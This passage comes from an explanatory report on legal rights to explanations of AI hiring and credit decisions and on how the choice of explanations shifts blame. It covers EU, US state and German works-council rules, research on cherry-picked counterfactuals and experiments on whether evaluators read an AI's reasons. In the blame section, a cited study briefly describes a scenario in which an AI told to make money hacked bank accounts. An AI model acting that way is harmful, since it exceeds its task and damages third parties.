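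The preamble to the amendments extends the exemption to later copies of the same type and model, so new customers could buy an old design without triggering the new duties. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

An applicant who relied on Article 86 alone in December 2026 would have a weak case, although the article is formally in force. The exemption refers to the whole regulation, with an exception only for prohibited practices, so a court would have to depart from its plain wording to help the applicant. There is a respectable argument for reading the exemption more narrowly. The preamble justifies it by providers' need for time and mentions certification and product requirements, and explaining a decision to one applicant does not require a new certificate.

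Applicants may also have trouble enforcing Article 86. A legal opinion on the website of Austria's social ministry examines whether people could bring private claims under it, alongside claims for damages under the GDPR and Austrian equal-treatment law.

What counts as an adequate explanation is also unsettled. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which discusses credit scoring, notes that lawmakers added Article 86 late in the drafting. It concludes that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and argues for reading "explanation" broadly, so that a lender would have to justify its decision. For applicant 217, a narrow reading would require the company to disclose that missing SQL lowered the score, while a broad one might also require it to show why a stock analyst needs SQL.

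### Access on request

European applicants have a firmer right under Article 15 of the GDPR, at least where a decision is solely automated. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

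The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, could satisfy the GDPR.

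By that standard, "With SQL on the résumé, the score would have been 60" is a promising answer to applicant 217. But the judgment requires an account of the principles actually applied, so a company that chose this counterfactual to hide another that revealed discrimination would be taking a legal risk.

The Court also held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. This is stricter than Colorado's rule, which lets the deployer withhold a trade secret as long as it discloses that it did so.

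California's access right will resemble the European one. From January 2027, a business that receives a request must explain why it used the system, how the system processed the applicant's information to produce an output, and how the business used that output in the decision. The explanation may include the factors and the score, so applicant 217 could learn more in California than in Colorado. Unlike Colorado's notice after a rejection, however, applicants get this explanation only if they ask for it and the decision was automated enough for the regulations to apply.

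### Applicant scores as consumer reports

A lawsuit against the vendor Eightfold AI could give American job applicants information earlier, when it is more useful. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, who also want to represent other applicants, allege that the company violated the FCRA and two California laws. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports their central allegation, which is that Eightfold collects data from online sources, including social media profiles, and sells large employers tools for ranking candidates, while applicants have no chance to correct mistakes.

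The legal question is whether an applicant's "Match Score" is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) notes that Congress passed the Act in 1970, long before algorithmic hiring. Its definition of a consumer report is broad, though, and covers information from a consumer reporting agency about a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics that an employer uses to decide whether to hire them. According to Akin Gump (2026), the complaint alleges that Eightfold labelled people "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reviewed their applications.

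If a score is a consumer report under the FCRA, an employer must tell the applicant that it may obtain one and get the applicant's written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. If the applicant disputes the report's accuracy, the agency that produced it must investigate, normally within 30 days. Applicant 217 could then point out the overlooked SQL before the company had filled all 40 interview places. No other law in the table guarantees that chance. The FCRA doesn't require the report to contain reasons, though. Applicant 217 could spot the mistake if the report listed the skills the AI had found, but not if it gave only the score of 46.

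The outcome may depend on where a vendor gets its data. If the vendor adds information from social media and sells the result to many employers, it looks much like a traditional background-check company. If it only processes the résumés that one employer has received, it can argue that it supplies software and the employer does its own evaluation. A win for Kistler and Bhaumik might not cover every AI score. Akin Gump reported that by late April 2026 the case had moved from state court to the federal court for Northern California.

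### How a human reviewer changes what applicants get

The logistics company could organise its screening in one of three ways. In the first, nobody opens the files marked "reject". In the second, the recruiter opens them, glances at the résumé and nearly always follows the AI. In the third, the recruiter reads each résumé, uses the score as one consideration and often disagrees with it. The table shows which laws would probably cover the decision about applicant 217 in each case, ignoring start dates and the exemption for older systems.

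| Law | Nobody opens the file | Recruiter nearly always follows the AI | Recruiter uses the score but often disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| California privacy regulations | Yes | Depends on the quality of the review | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the decision rests on the score |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the score affects the outcome |

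ECOA is not in the table because it covers lending, not jobs. A lender has the same duty to give reasons whether a computer or a person refused the loan. The FCRA also makes no exception for human decisions. According to an analysis on Bloomberg Government, the FCRA's duties can apply whenever data from a consumer report influences an employment decision, whether a recruiter or a model makes the decision.

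Article 22 of the GDPR allows decisions "based solely on automated processing" only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. The person affected can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Read literally, "solely" would let a company avoid the article by having someone click "confirm". The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision.

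The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, neither company would have to explain anything useful, because the agency could say that it did not decide and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. A vendor's score that determines nearly every rejection looks similar, but the judgment gives no percentage for how often a company must follow a score to draw strongly on it. If the recruiter overrode 5 percent of the AI's rejections, a court might still find that the company drew strongly on the score, but that finding would be hard to defend if the recruiter overrode 40 percent.

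California instead describes what the human has to do. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply to a company if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A recruiter who spends half a minute on each of the 360 files marked "reject" might have the knowledge and authority but would have trouble proving that they did the review.

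Under these conditions, clear reasons for an output also help a company avoid the duty to give applicants an explanation, because they help show that its recruiter understands the output. If those reasons are narratives like the ones at MIT Solve, the company could appear more compliant while its human review became weaker. The regulations would work better if companies had to show that their reviewers could spot errors, for instance in test files with known mistakes.

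Colorado's act avoids most of this argument because it applies whenever the AI's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, including by ranking, scoring or recommending. Applicants keep their rights even if a recruiter reviews every file. If the recruiter ignored the score, the company could argue that the output had no effect, but having bought the system would make that claim harder to believe.

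A vendor might also try to avoid the act by removing the number and leaving only a paragraph of prose, because the act excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person. That would not be enough if the paragraph contained an inference that influenced the decision. For example, "Four years in stock control, no SQL listed" is a summary, but "A doubtful fit for the role" is closer to a recommendation.

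The AI Act takes a similar approach to Colorado's but exempts some systems that only perform preparatory tasks. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, address companies that add a human reviewer to keep a system out of the high-risk class. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that this doesn't work if the reviewer can't in fact overturn the system's output. Article 86 of the Act fills a gap in the GDPR. Its right to an explanation applies only where European law doesn't already provide one, so it is most valuable to people rejected by a human who relied on an AI.

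Connecticut's privacy act also no longer limits people's rights over profiling to solely automated decisions. Under an amendment in effect since July 2026, those rights, including a right to learn the reason for a decision where feasible, apply to any automated decision with significant effects. The act excludes job applicants, however, so it would not help applicant 217.

Rules that ignore the quality of human review also have a drawback. In Colorado, a company that carefully reads all 400 applications with a score beside them owes its applicants the same notices as one that reads only 40, so it gets no legal benefit from the 15 extra hours. In California, good enough human review removes the right to an explanation, but the review happens inside the company, so applicant 217 can't tell from a rejection letter whether the recruiter's review met the test.

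## Who chooses what is explained?

An employer should usually choose what its own recruiters see, because it knows the job and can test the screen on them. But someone with no stake in the result should be able to check that choice. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) compares what vendors, deployers, regulators, auditors and applicants each control and cannot see. The table extends that comparison to recruiters and staff representatives, and adds what each party might gain.

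| Who chooses | What they know best | What they might gain | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the system works, and how it behaves for many employers | A product that looks fair and attracts few complaints | Auditors and regulators, if they get access |
| Deployer | The job, the cut-off and its own recruiters | Faster screening, and less evidence for lawsuits | Courts, regulators and staff representatives |
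| Evaluator | Facts about the job or the applicant that the AI lacks | Less reading and fewer uncomfortable decisions | The deployer, if it records what evaluators open |
| Regulator | Complaints and audit reports from many companies | Rules that are easy to enforce | Courts and legislators |
| Staff representatives | How recruiters really use the screen | Less monitoring of staff | Their members and labour courts |
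| Applicants | Their own record | Reasons that help them to appeal or improve | The deployer, for instance with a skills test |

### How a vendor can pick a flattering method

The vendor decides which explanations the software can produce, and different methods give different reasons for the same recommendation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used four common methods to explain one person's result from a model that predicted incomes from 12 facts. The method that calculates Shapley values gave a large role to the first fact on the list, while the one that works from counterfactuals gave the largest role to the ninth.

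None of the four had made an arithmetical mistake. The methods measure different things, and nothing in the model determines which is the right thing to measure. The provider can also influence the result through the method's settings, the comparison group and the exact shape of the model's boundary between acceptance and rejection.

The freedom to choose an explanation does little harm when developers are looking for faults in their own system, because they want the most informative answer. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context. A company and an applicant it has rejected are in an adversarial context, because the company expects the applicant to use the explanation against it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations calculated after a decision are unsuitable in adversarial contexts. That conclusion is too strong for counterfactual explanations, which anyone with access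 to the system can test, although the company still chooses which true ones to give the applicant.

Even the way a system groups its data can change an explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that replacing exact ages with age bands moved age by up to 20 places in a ranking of facts by importance. Someone who wanted age to look unimportant could try several sets of bands and keep the one that ranked age lowest.

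Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give a precise meaning to "convenient". They call a counterfactual cherry-picked if it is not the best one under the rule the provider really uses to rank them. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Several changes would have got her the loan, including these two:

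| What would have had to differ | Facts changed | Distance from her real file |
|---|---|---|
| An income of €28,000, and being male | 2 | 1.044 |
| An income of €26,000, a permanent job, and being 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

To calculate the distance, the lender puts every fact on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the square root of the summed squares of the changes:

first option: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044

second option: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

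A lender that prefers the explanation with the fewest changes has to tell the applicant about the role of her gender. If it prefers the shortest distance instead, it tells her about her job and leaves gender out. Both rules are reasonable, but it is a problem if the lender looks at the possible explanations first and then announces whichever rule produces the one it likes.

Auditors would struggle to catch a provider that secretly withholds certain explanations. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that claimed to prefer counterfactuals with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any involving sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor with the provider's code who checked ten people would have found nothing wrong. Among 100 people, eight explanations broke the stated rule. Average quality was also a poor warning sign. The search for counterfactuals was partly random, and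 in 25 of 100 paired runs, explanations from the provider that hid these facts needed fewer changes on average than those from the provider that hid nothing.

Popoola and Sheppard describe a proof that a provider can make an unfair model look fair even to an auditor who sees all of its predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations calculated afterwards. Auditors therefore still need to run altered files through the model again. Hinns and colleagues recommend setting the explanation procedure in advance instead of trying to detect manipulation later. The logistics company could write the method, settings, comparison group and tie-breaking rule into its vendor contract before the first application arrives.

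### What employers can't see

The employer chooses the vendor and the cut-off, but it often knows little about what it has bought. Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed research on hiring systems and compared how European, New York and Colorado rules divide responsibility for them. They cite a count of more than 250 commercial AI tools for human resources. One company may supply the program that extracts facts from résumés and another the program that ranks applicants, before the employer applies its cut-off.

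Suppose applicant 217's résumé lists SQL on its second page, but the first vendor's program misses it. The second vendor's program receives a file without SQL, deducts 14 points and reports "SQL missing". This report accurately explains the ranking but is wrong about the applicant. The recruiter sees only a plausible reason, since the first vendor never sees the rejection and the second never sees the résumé.

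Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that none of these companies would see enough to audit the whole system, even if they all cooperated. The companies could still trace this mistake together if each had kept records. The researchers recommend logging which version of each program handled a decision, what cut-off applied, and who overrode the result. They also want contracts to state who must correct which kind of fault, because the employer may be legally responsible for a program that only the vendor can change.

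Employers have reasons to disclose little. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission yearly bias audits and publish summaries. It puts no duties on vendors, which can cite trade secrets and refuse to take part. According to research that Sharma and Molamohammadi cite, only 5 percent of employers posted the required reports, though some of the others may have fallen outside the law's narrow scope. A separate analysis of 116 audits found missing demographic data and opaque methods. These findings concern audits, not explanations, but they weigh against letting employers decide what to disclose.

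*The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, distinguishes systems that a buyer lacks the training to understand from those that a vendor deliberately keeps secret. An employer can address the first problem by hiring a statistician. To address the second, it needs a contract that lets it rerun files and see how the vendor calculates the reasons. It has the most power to demand these terms before it signs.

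### Evaluators often look at the score and skip the reasons

An employer could put the AI's reasons behind a button and let recruiters choose whether to see them. Chan (2026) tested what people do with such a choice when real loans depend on it, in *Preference for Explainable AI*. His 2,512 participants, recruited online, acted as loan officers for a private American lender. Each saw a pair of unemployed people who had asked for $10,000, with details such as income, race and gender (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*). An AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10 percent and the other's above 90 percent. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both loans.

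Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 percent of participants looked at the risk scores when they had the choice, but only about 45 percent looked at the explanations. Tying pay to loan repayment widened the difference. Participants who earned a dollar if the loan was repaid sought the scores more often than those who earned a fixed bonus of 50 cents. They were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper. When Chan hinted that the AI might have used race and gender, that gap was about 10 points.

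Chan then ran a version that replaced race and gender with whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even, and the gap between the two pay groups almost vanished. People paid for repayment were evidently avoiding information that might have made the profitable choice uncomfortable, rather than explanations in general. Chan calls this wilful ignorance.

When an explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants became 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. This was an increase of about 41 percent from an implied baseline of roughly 18 percent. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not account for the change. About three-quarters still did not treat the borrowers equally after seeing the explanation, so making everyone read it would have left most decisions unchanged.

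Chan also let people reduce the bonus of another participant who had followed a biased recommendation. They imposed 51 percent higher penalties when the other person had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered, a choice many participants had made themselves. However, punishing was almost free. Under the plan Chan registered in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), each dollar taken away cost the punisher one cent.

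The participants were not professional lenders and would not have to defend their decisions later. A recruiter who knows that the company records every click might open more explanations, or open them without reading. The bonuses were also tiny, and larger ones could have a different effect. But even participants with fixed pay often skipped the explanations, and many employers give recruiters another motive to skip them by rewarding speed.

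### Reasons that people undervalue

In a second experiment, Chan removed the question of fairness and tested whether people recognise when an explanation would help them. Participants predicted whether a past borrower with a two-year employment gap had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled "high risk". They could buy one line that named the main reason for the label. The computer set the price at random and sold them the line only if they had offered at least that much, so they gained nothing by understating its value to them.

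After making a first offer, participants received a free note revealing that the borrower had spent the two years on an accredited training programme, whereas most gaps in the AI's data followed a dismissal. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants now knew that if the gap was the reason for the label, the AI had misread it.

An invented example from hiring shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose half of the AI's rejections of people with employment gaps are based mainly on the gap and half on something else, and 80 percent of each kind are right. A recruiter who knows nothing more should follow every rejection, so learning the reason for one wouldn't change the decision. Now suppose the recruiter learns that an applicant spent the gap on training, and that gap-based rejections of such people are right only 30 percent of the time.

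correct without the reason = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 55 percent

correct with the reason = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 75 percent

When the recruiter sees the reason for each rejection, they override the ones based on the gap and accept the others. The explanation adds nothing until the recruiter learns about the training, after which it adds 20 points.

By contrast, Chan's participants lowered their offers by 25.6 percent after reading the note, perhaps because they felt it already contained what they needed. Offers rose by 23.7 percent only when Chan explained the logic to people. His registered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), describes this aid as a short walkthrough of two cases, one in which the explanation identifies the gap and one in which it does not.

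This seems to conflict with the hiring experiment in which the AI's reasoning led people to make less use of facts that only they knew, but the explanations were quite different. Chan sold a single line naming one factor, which people could combine with their own knowledge, while participants in the hiring experiment read an argument for the AI's verdict. A recruiter who knows why applicant 217 was out of work only needs to know whether the gap mattered.

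In Harvard Business Review's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), Chan argues that companies can't leave explanations entirely to individual choice when people have an incentive not to look. He recommends training staff and giving them incentives to review the AI's reasons and document their assessment. Showing explanations on every screen would not be enough, since Spillner and colleagues found that the vast majority of their participants did not read every explanation in detail. The logistics company could show its recruiter a short list of factors and assign the search for race and gender effects to someone whose pay doesn't depend on filling the 40 places.

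Evaluators also shape what other people hear. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) draws on a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, in which employees rarely passed on AI outputs unchanged. If applicant 217 phones to ask what went wrong, the recruiter may give their own version of the AI's reason.

### Staff representatives, regulators and applicants

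Staff representatives know things about the screen that managers may not, such as which explanations recruiters ignore. Herrmann points out that management's rules take effect only to the extent that they become part of everyday habits. Recruiters may therefore not read a display they had no part in choosing.

In Germany, works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have legal power over some of these choices. An employer needs the council's consent to guidelines for selecting new staff, and since 2021 the law has explicitly included guidelines drawn up with AI. The council can also bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense. In companies with more than 20 employees, the employer must show the council the application documents before each hire. German courts have interpreted this to include rejected applicants' files, so a works council could look at a résumé that no recruiter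 had seen.

Councils also have a say over technology that can monitor staff. In January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg refused a works council's request to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT. The employees used their own accounts through a web browser, so the employer couldn't see what they did. A council would probably have a say over a hiring screen that records whether each recruiter opened the AI's reasons and how often they overrode it, because that is much closer to monitoring.

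No published dispute appears to be about the explanations themselves. If one arose, the council's interests might differ from the applicants', because the council represents the recruiters, who may object to records that would show them relying too much on the AI. The company could offer to report results only for groups of recruiters, which would still show whether a display worked.

Regulators see more companies than anyone else but rarely see inside their systems. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that regulators rely on complaints and documents from the companies they are supposed to check. Harvard's Ash Center warns that transparency rules are political compromises, which companies can shape in their own favour. For example, a vendor whose software produces only general criteria would welcome a rule that accepts them as an explanation.

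A regulator can reduce its dependence on industry by running tests, which are a better basis for a rule than asking people which explanation they like. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes an experiment on credit decisions that compared three treatment groups with a control group on how many of five profiles people judged correctly. The FCA also planned to analyse different kinds of error separately, including predictions that were wrong because of the data.

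Applicants know their own records best, but they can't compare them with anyone else's. They could sensibly choose the form of their own explanation, such as a counterfactual or a list of factors. But they lack the information to choose what recruiters should see, because they never learn how it affects decisions about other applicants.

### A trial that an employer could run

An employer could test which display is best by randomly assigning evaluators to different displays, such as a bare recommendation and one with reasons, and having them decide on every file, including those marked "reject". A second panel would then read the same files without knowing the AI's output, the first decision or the display. The employer would count a false rejection whenever an evaluator turned down an applicant the panel thinks should have advanced. Unlike interviewing a sample of rejected people, this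 uses no interview places, and the employer could still invite any applicant the panel would have advanced.

The number of decisions needed depends on the size of the effect. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of qualified applicants that evaluators reject under the two displays. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none, the standard approximation is

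decisions per display = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For a rise in false rejections from 20 to 25 percent, that is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,100. The next table gives the figures for other increases.

| False rejections rise from 20 percent to | Decisions on qualified applicants per display |
|---|---|
| 40 percent | 80 |
| 30 percent | 290 |
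| 25 percent | 1,100 |
| 22 percent | 6,500 |

A small trial would therefore detect severe harm from a display but miss moderate harm, such as a rise from 20 to 25 percent in the share of qualified applicants rejected. With that rise, one more qualified applicant in every 20 loses the chance of an interview.

Only decisions about qualified applicants count. If a quarter of the logistics company's 400 applicants are qualified, each vacancy provides 100 such decisions, or 50 per display. The company would need 22 vacancies of this size. Two panel members would each have to read all 8,800 files, which would take 880 hours in total at three minutes per file.

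Repeated decisions by the same person raise the number further, because a strict recruiter is strict on every file and 50 decisions by one person contain less information than 50 by different people. Statisticians multiply the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of decisions per evaluator and *r* measures how alike one evaluator's decisions are. With 50 decisions each and an *r* of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. The trial would need almost 3,800 decisions per display, from about 75 recruiters in each group. Letting every recruiter use both displays, on files chosen at random, would cancel out most of the difference between strict and lenient people. But habits from one display could then carry over to the other.

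The panel will make mistakes too. Suppose one in ten of the people it calls qualified is not, and evaluators reject 80 percent of such people under either display. The measured rejection rates would then be 26 and 30.5 percent instead of 20 and 25. Because the difference would shrink from 5 points to 4.5, the trial would need nearly 1,600 decisions per display, before adjusting for repeated decisions.

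The employer should count wrong advances and time spent as well as false rejections. Otherwise, it might choose a display that avoids false rejections only because it leads recruiters to advance everyone. It should also record whether recruiters opened the reasons. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) distinguish the most that anyone could gain from an explanation from its actual effect on people's decisions, which is what a trial measures. If the reasons make no difference, they may contain nothing useful, or recruiters may be ignoring something useful. The employer would need a different remedy for each problem.

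### Who is able to find out

The logistics company has one recruiter, so it can't run this trial alone. Even after 22 vacancies, it would have learned only how one person reacts to two displays. Large employers, big universities and banks might have enough evaluators. A smaller organisation would have to pool its results with others that use the same system.

A vendor could collect the data much faster. If each of pymetrics's 156 client employers had filled one job from 400 applicants, a quarter of them qualified, that would have produced 15,600 relevant decisions. A vendor can also change the display for all its clients at once, and keep the system's version fixed so that an update doesn't spoil the comparison. But it would need its clients' permission to see their decisions. It also profits from a favourable result, and could test ten displays and publish only the one that did well.

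Registering a study's plan in advance makes selective reporting harder. Chan recorded his design, main outcomes and planned sample of 2,500 in a public registry before the main experiment began, so readers can compare what he reported with what he set out to measure. A vendor could do the same and have an independent panel reread the files. Regulators could also ask for a preregistered trial of this kind before they accept a vendor's claim that its explanations help recruiters catch mistakes.

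## How explanations change who is held responsible

An explanation can move blame towards the recruiter who read it, but it does not free the employer from legal liability. An American court is also considering whether a vendor shares that liability. Suppose applicant 217 did list SQL on the résumé's second page, but the vendor's program missed it. The AI marks the file "reject", the recruiter opens it and agrees, and the company loses a good analyst.

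Whether something caused the rejection depends on what would have happened without it. Blame is people's judgment about who behaved badly, and liability is what a court can make someone pay or put right. The table shows how cause and blame may change depending on what the recruiter saw.

| What the recruiter saw | What caused the false rejection | Whom people may blame |
|---|---|---|
| "Reject" and "SQL missing" | The program's error, and a ten-second text search that the recruiter skipped | The recruiter, for not checking |
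| "Reject" alone | The program's error, and the company's choice to hide the reason | The company and the vendor |
| "Reject", with the reason behind a button that the recruiter did not press | The program's error, and the recruiter's choice not to look | The recruiter most of all |

The last column is a prediction, because no published experiment appears to have compared these three recruiters. Chan's lending experiment gives the bottom row some support, since participants punished wilful ignorance more heavily. But a recruiter with half a minute per file may have had no real chance to press the button, in which case much of the blame belongs to whoever set that pace.

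Nobody can observe what this recruiter would have done with a different screen. Across many files, though, an experiment can give an estimate. By Ayoubi's figures from MIT Solve, evaluators followed 60 percent of GPT-4's wrong rejections when they saw a narrative and 20 percent when they saw only the recommendation. So among the false rejections in the narrative group,

smallest share due to the narrative = (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 2/3

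At least two in three of the mistakes would not have happened without the narrative. These figures probably rest on very few applications, but the reasoning applies to any such experiment. The organisation that chose the display can be the main cause of a pattern of mistakes, even though an evaluator confirmed each mistake and appears to have caused it.

The employer is responsible for its recruiter's decisions with all three screens, so none of them changes who is liable. In the United States, an employer is not usually liable for carelessly overlooking a skill, but it can be liable for discrimination. The nine points that the AI deducted for the fourteen-month gap could therefore cost the company more than the missed SQL, especially if applicant 217 spent those months recovering from an illness.

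### Blaming the algorithm

Supporters of explainable AI often argue that explanations help people trace a bad decision to whoever built or used the system. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations produced after a decision could do the opposite. They start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame is a response to the reasons on which someone acted. A program that displays reasons seems to have acted on them. It can also seem to have intended the result and to have been able to produce a better one, and psychological research links both impressions to more blame. On this account, an explanation such as "SQL missing: −14" makes the AI seem responsible for a bad judgment, and people overlook the vendor that built it and the company that set the cut-off.

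Lima and colleagues worry that a developer could protect itself by encouraging the impression that its program is to blame. They do not claim that a program deserves blame. Blame could also fall on the applicant. A letter saying that SQL would have raised the score to 60 suggests that applicant 217 controlled the result, though the applicant had no say in the deduction or the cut-off. American law often leaves rejected applicants to prove discrimination. Giving them explanations could similarly make a failure to prove it look like their own fault, even if the explanations were no help.

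A later experiment gave little support to either side. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) had 209 US residents read about Taylor, a junior software developer whose job application an AI system rejected. One group got no reason for the rejection, another read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and a third read that the AI had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and the hiring company deserved.

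The explanation about experience made no detectable difference to how much people blamed the AI, the developer or the company. The explanation about gender raised blame for the developer and the company, but not for the AI. Which version people read accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in blame for the developer and 8 percent for the company. People's views of the AI depended more on their general attitude to machines. Those who mentioned the humans behind the AI when justifying their rating blamed it less.

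The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized difference, so they could have missed a small shift in blame. They also cite an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake. In a second experiment, on hospital triage, discriminatory reasons again increased blame for the developer. Blame for the hospital rose most when the patient died.

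In the hiring story, the AI made the decision and the "user" was the company, not a recruiter, so the story can't show whether a person who reads an explanation and follows it is blamed more. The discriminatory explanation was also far more candid than the reasoning in Karvonen and Marks's tests, which didn't mention race or gender. A company whose AI rejected Taylor for being a woman but cited her experience would presumably have been blamed no more than one whose AI did not discriminate. If the public reacts only to discrimination that an explanation reveals, a vendor has a reason to prefer explanations that reveal little.

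Newer studies don't settle whether people blame machines more than humans. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the AI more than the user and thought it better able to foresee the result (67.9 compared with 38.1). However, hacking bank accounts is very different from rejecting an application. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, notes that the comparison between humans and machines can go either way. In one earlier study, people blamed an automated driver less when a human driver had also made a mistake, while in another they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. The paper also cites research in which people held both developers and users responsible but expected developers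 to pay more, so knowing whom people blame isn't enough to tell who they think should pay.

### Answering for decisions made elsewhere

Other researchers have the opposite worry, that the nearest person will take the blame for a system they don't control. Madeleine Elish, who studies technology and society, calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, she argues, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system. At the logistics company, this would be the recruiter who confirmed the "reject" on applicant 217.

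In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) spoke with 16 American workers about the AI systems they used. Five worked in banking or lending, where software approved or refused loans and staff told the customers. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it." Lee and colleagues call such workers "explainers-of-record", meaning that they answer for an institution's AI decision to the people it affects. Yet staff often got little more from the system than "no" or "refer with caution". One loan officer said they could only apologise when the system approved one of two friends in very similar situations and refused the other.

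American lenders must give applicants a written notice, but it doesn't help the staff who deal with those applicants. The staff wanted to know which factors had counted and what the customer could change. When the researchers asked the staff to design explanations, they wrote them for customers and included counterfactuals.

Better explanations would solve only part of the problem. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical events or natural disasters. They thought the system had missed these circumstances, but they had few ways to add them. If the system had given "recent bankruptcy" as its reason, they could have explained the refusal accurately but still not corrected it. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain accountable for decisions that the AI now has the authority to make. An employer would have to remove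 it by giving staff the power to change those decisions or making someone else accountable for them.

Formal power to override may not be enough either. A recruiting director in the same study could disagree with the AI, but then had to justify the choice to colleagues. The director said that choosing someone else "feels like the decision that needs defending." A recruiter in that position takes a personal risk by overriding a wrong "reject" and almost none by following it, since the company will rarely learn that it was wrong. An employer could even out the risk by asking for a reason whether the recruiter follows the AI or overrides it. However, the study has only one participant from recruitment, and it records only how workers felt, so it doesn't show whether anyone punished them.

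Recruiters often feel firmly in control. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who used generative AI. Most said they alone made the hiring decisions and the AI did only minor tasks. Yet some had it write the job description, the interview questions and the scoring guide, and then summarise the interviews. One passed its summaries to hiring managers and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. The researchers call the AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes what recruiters look for and what they see before they make any decision.

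One senior recruiter let an AI agent screen applicants and moved those it approved to interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control, partly because "I am still the responsible one". She took her responsibility as a sign of control, although people normally hold someone responsible because that person had control. An investigator who relied on her account would conclude that she had decided which applicants to interview, when she may hardly have been involved in the decision.

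Surati and colleagues inferred the AI's influence from what recruiters told them and did not observe any decisions. A recruiter can also carefully edit a job description that AI drafted. But several participants felt they had to use AI because managers demanded it or competitors had it. The researchers also saw signs that people, especially junior recruiters, were losing the skills needed to check its work.

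An explanation can hide this earlier influence. Suppose a language model drafted the logistics company's advertisement and added SQL because similar advertisements mention it. The ranking program then deducts 14 points and reports "SQL missing". The recruiter accepts this reason, which accurately describes the deduction, but nobody at the company decided that a stock analyst needs SQL.

### What the courts have decided about vendors

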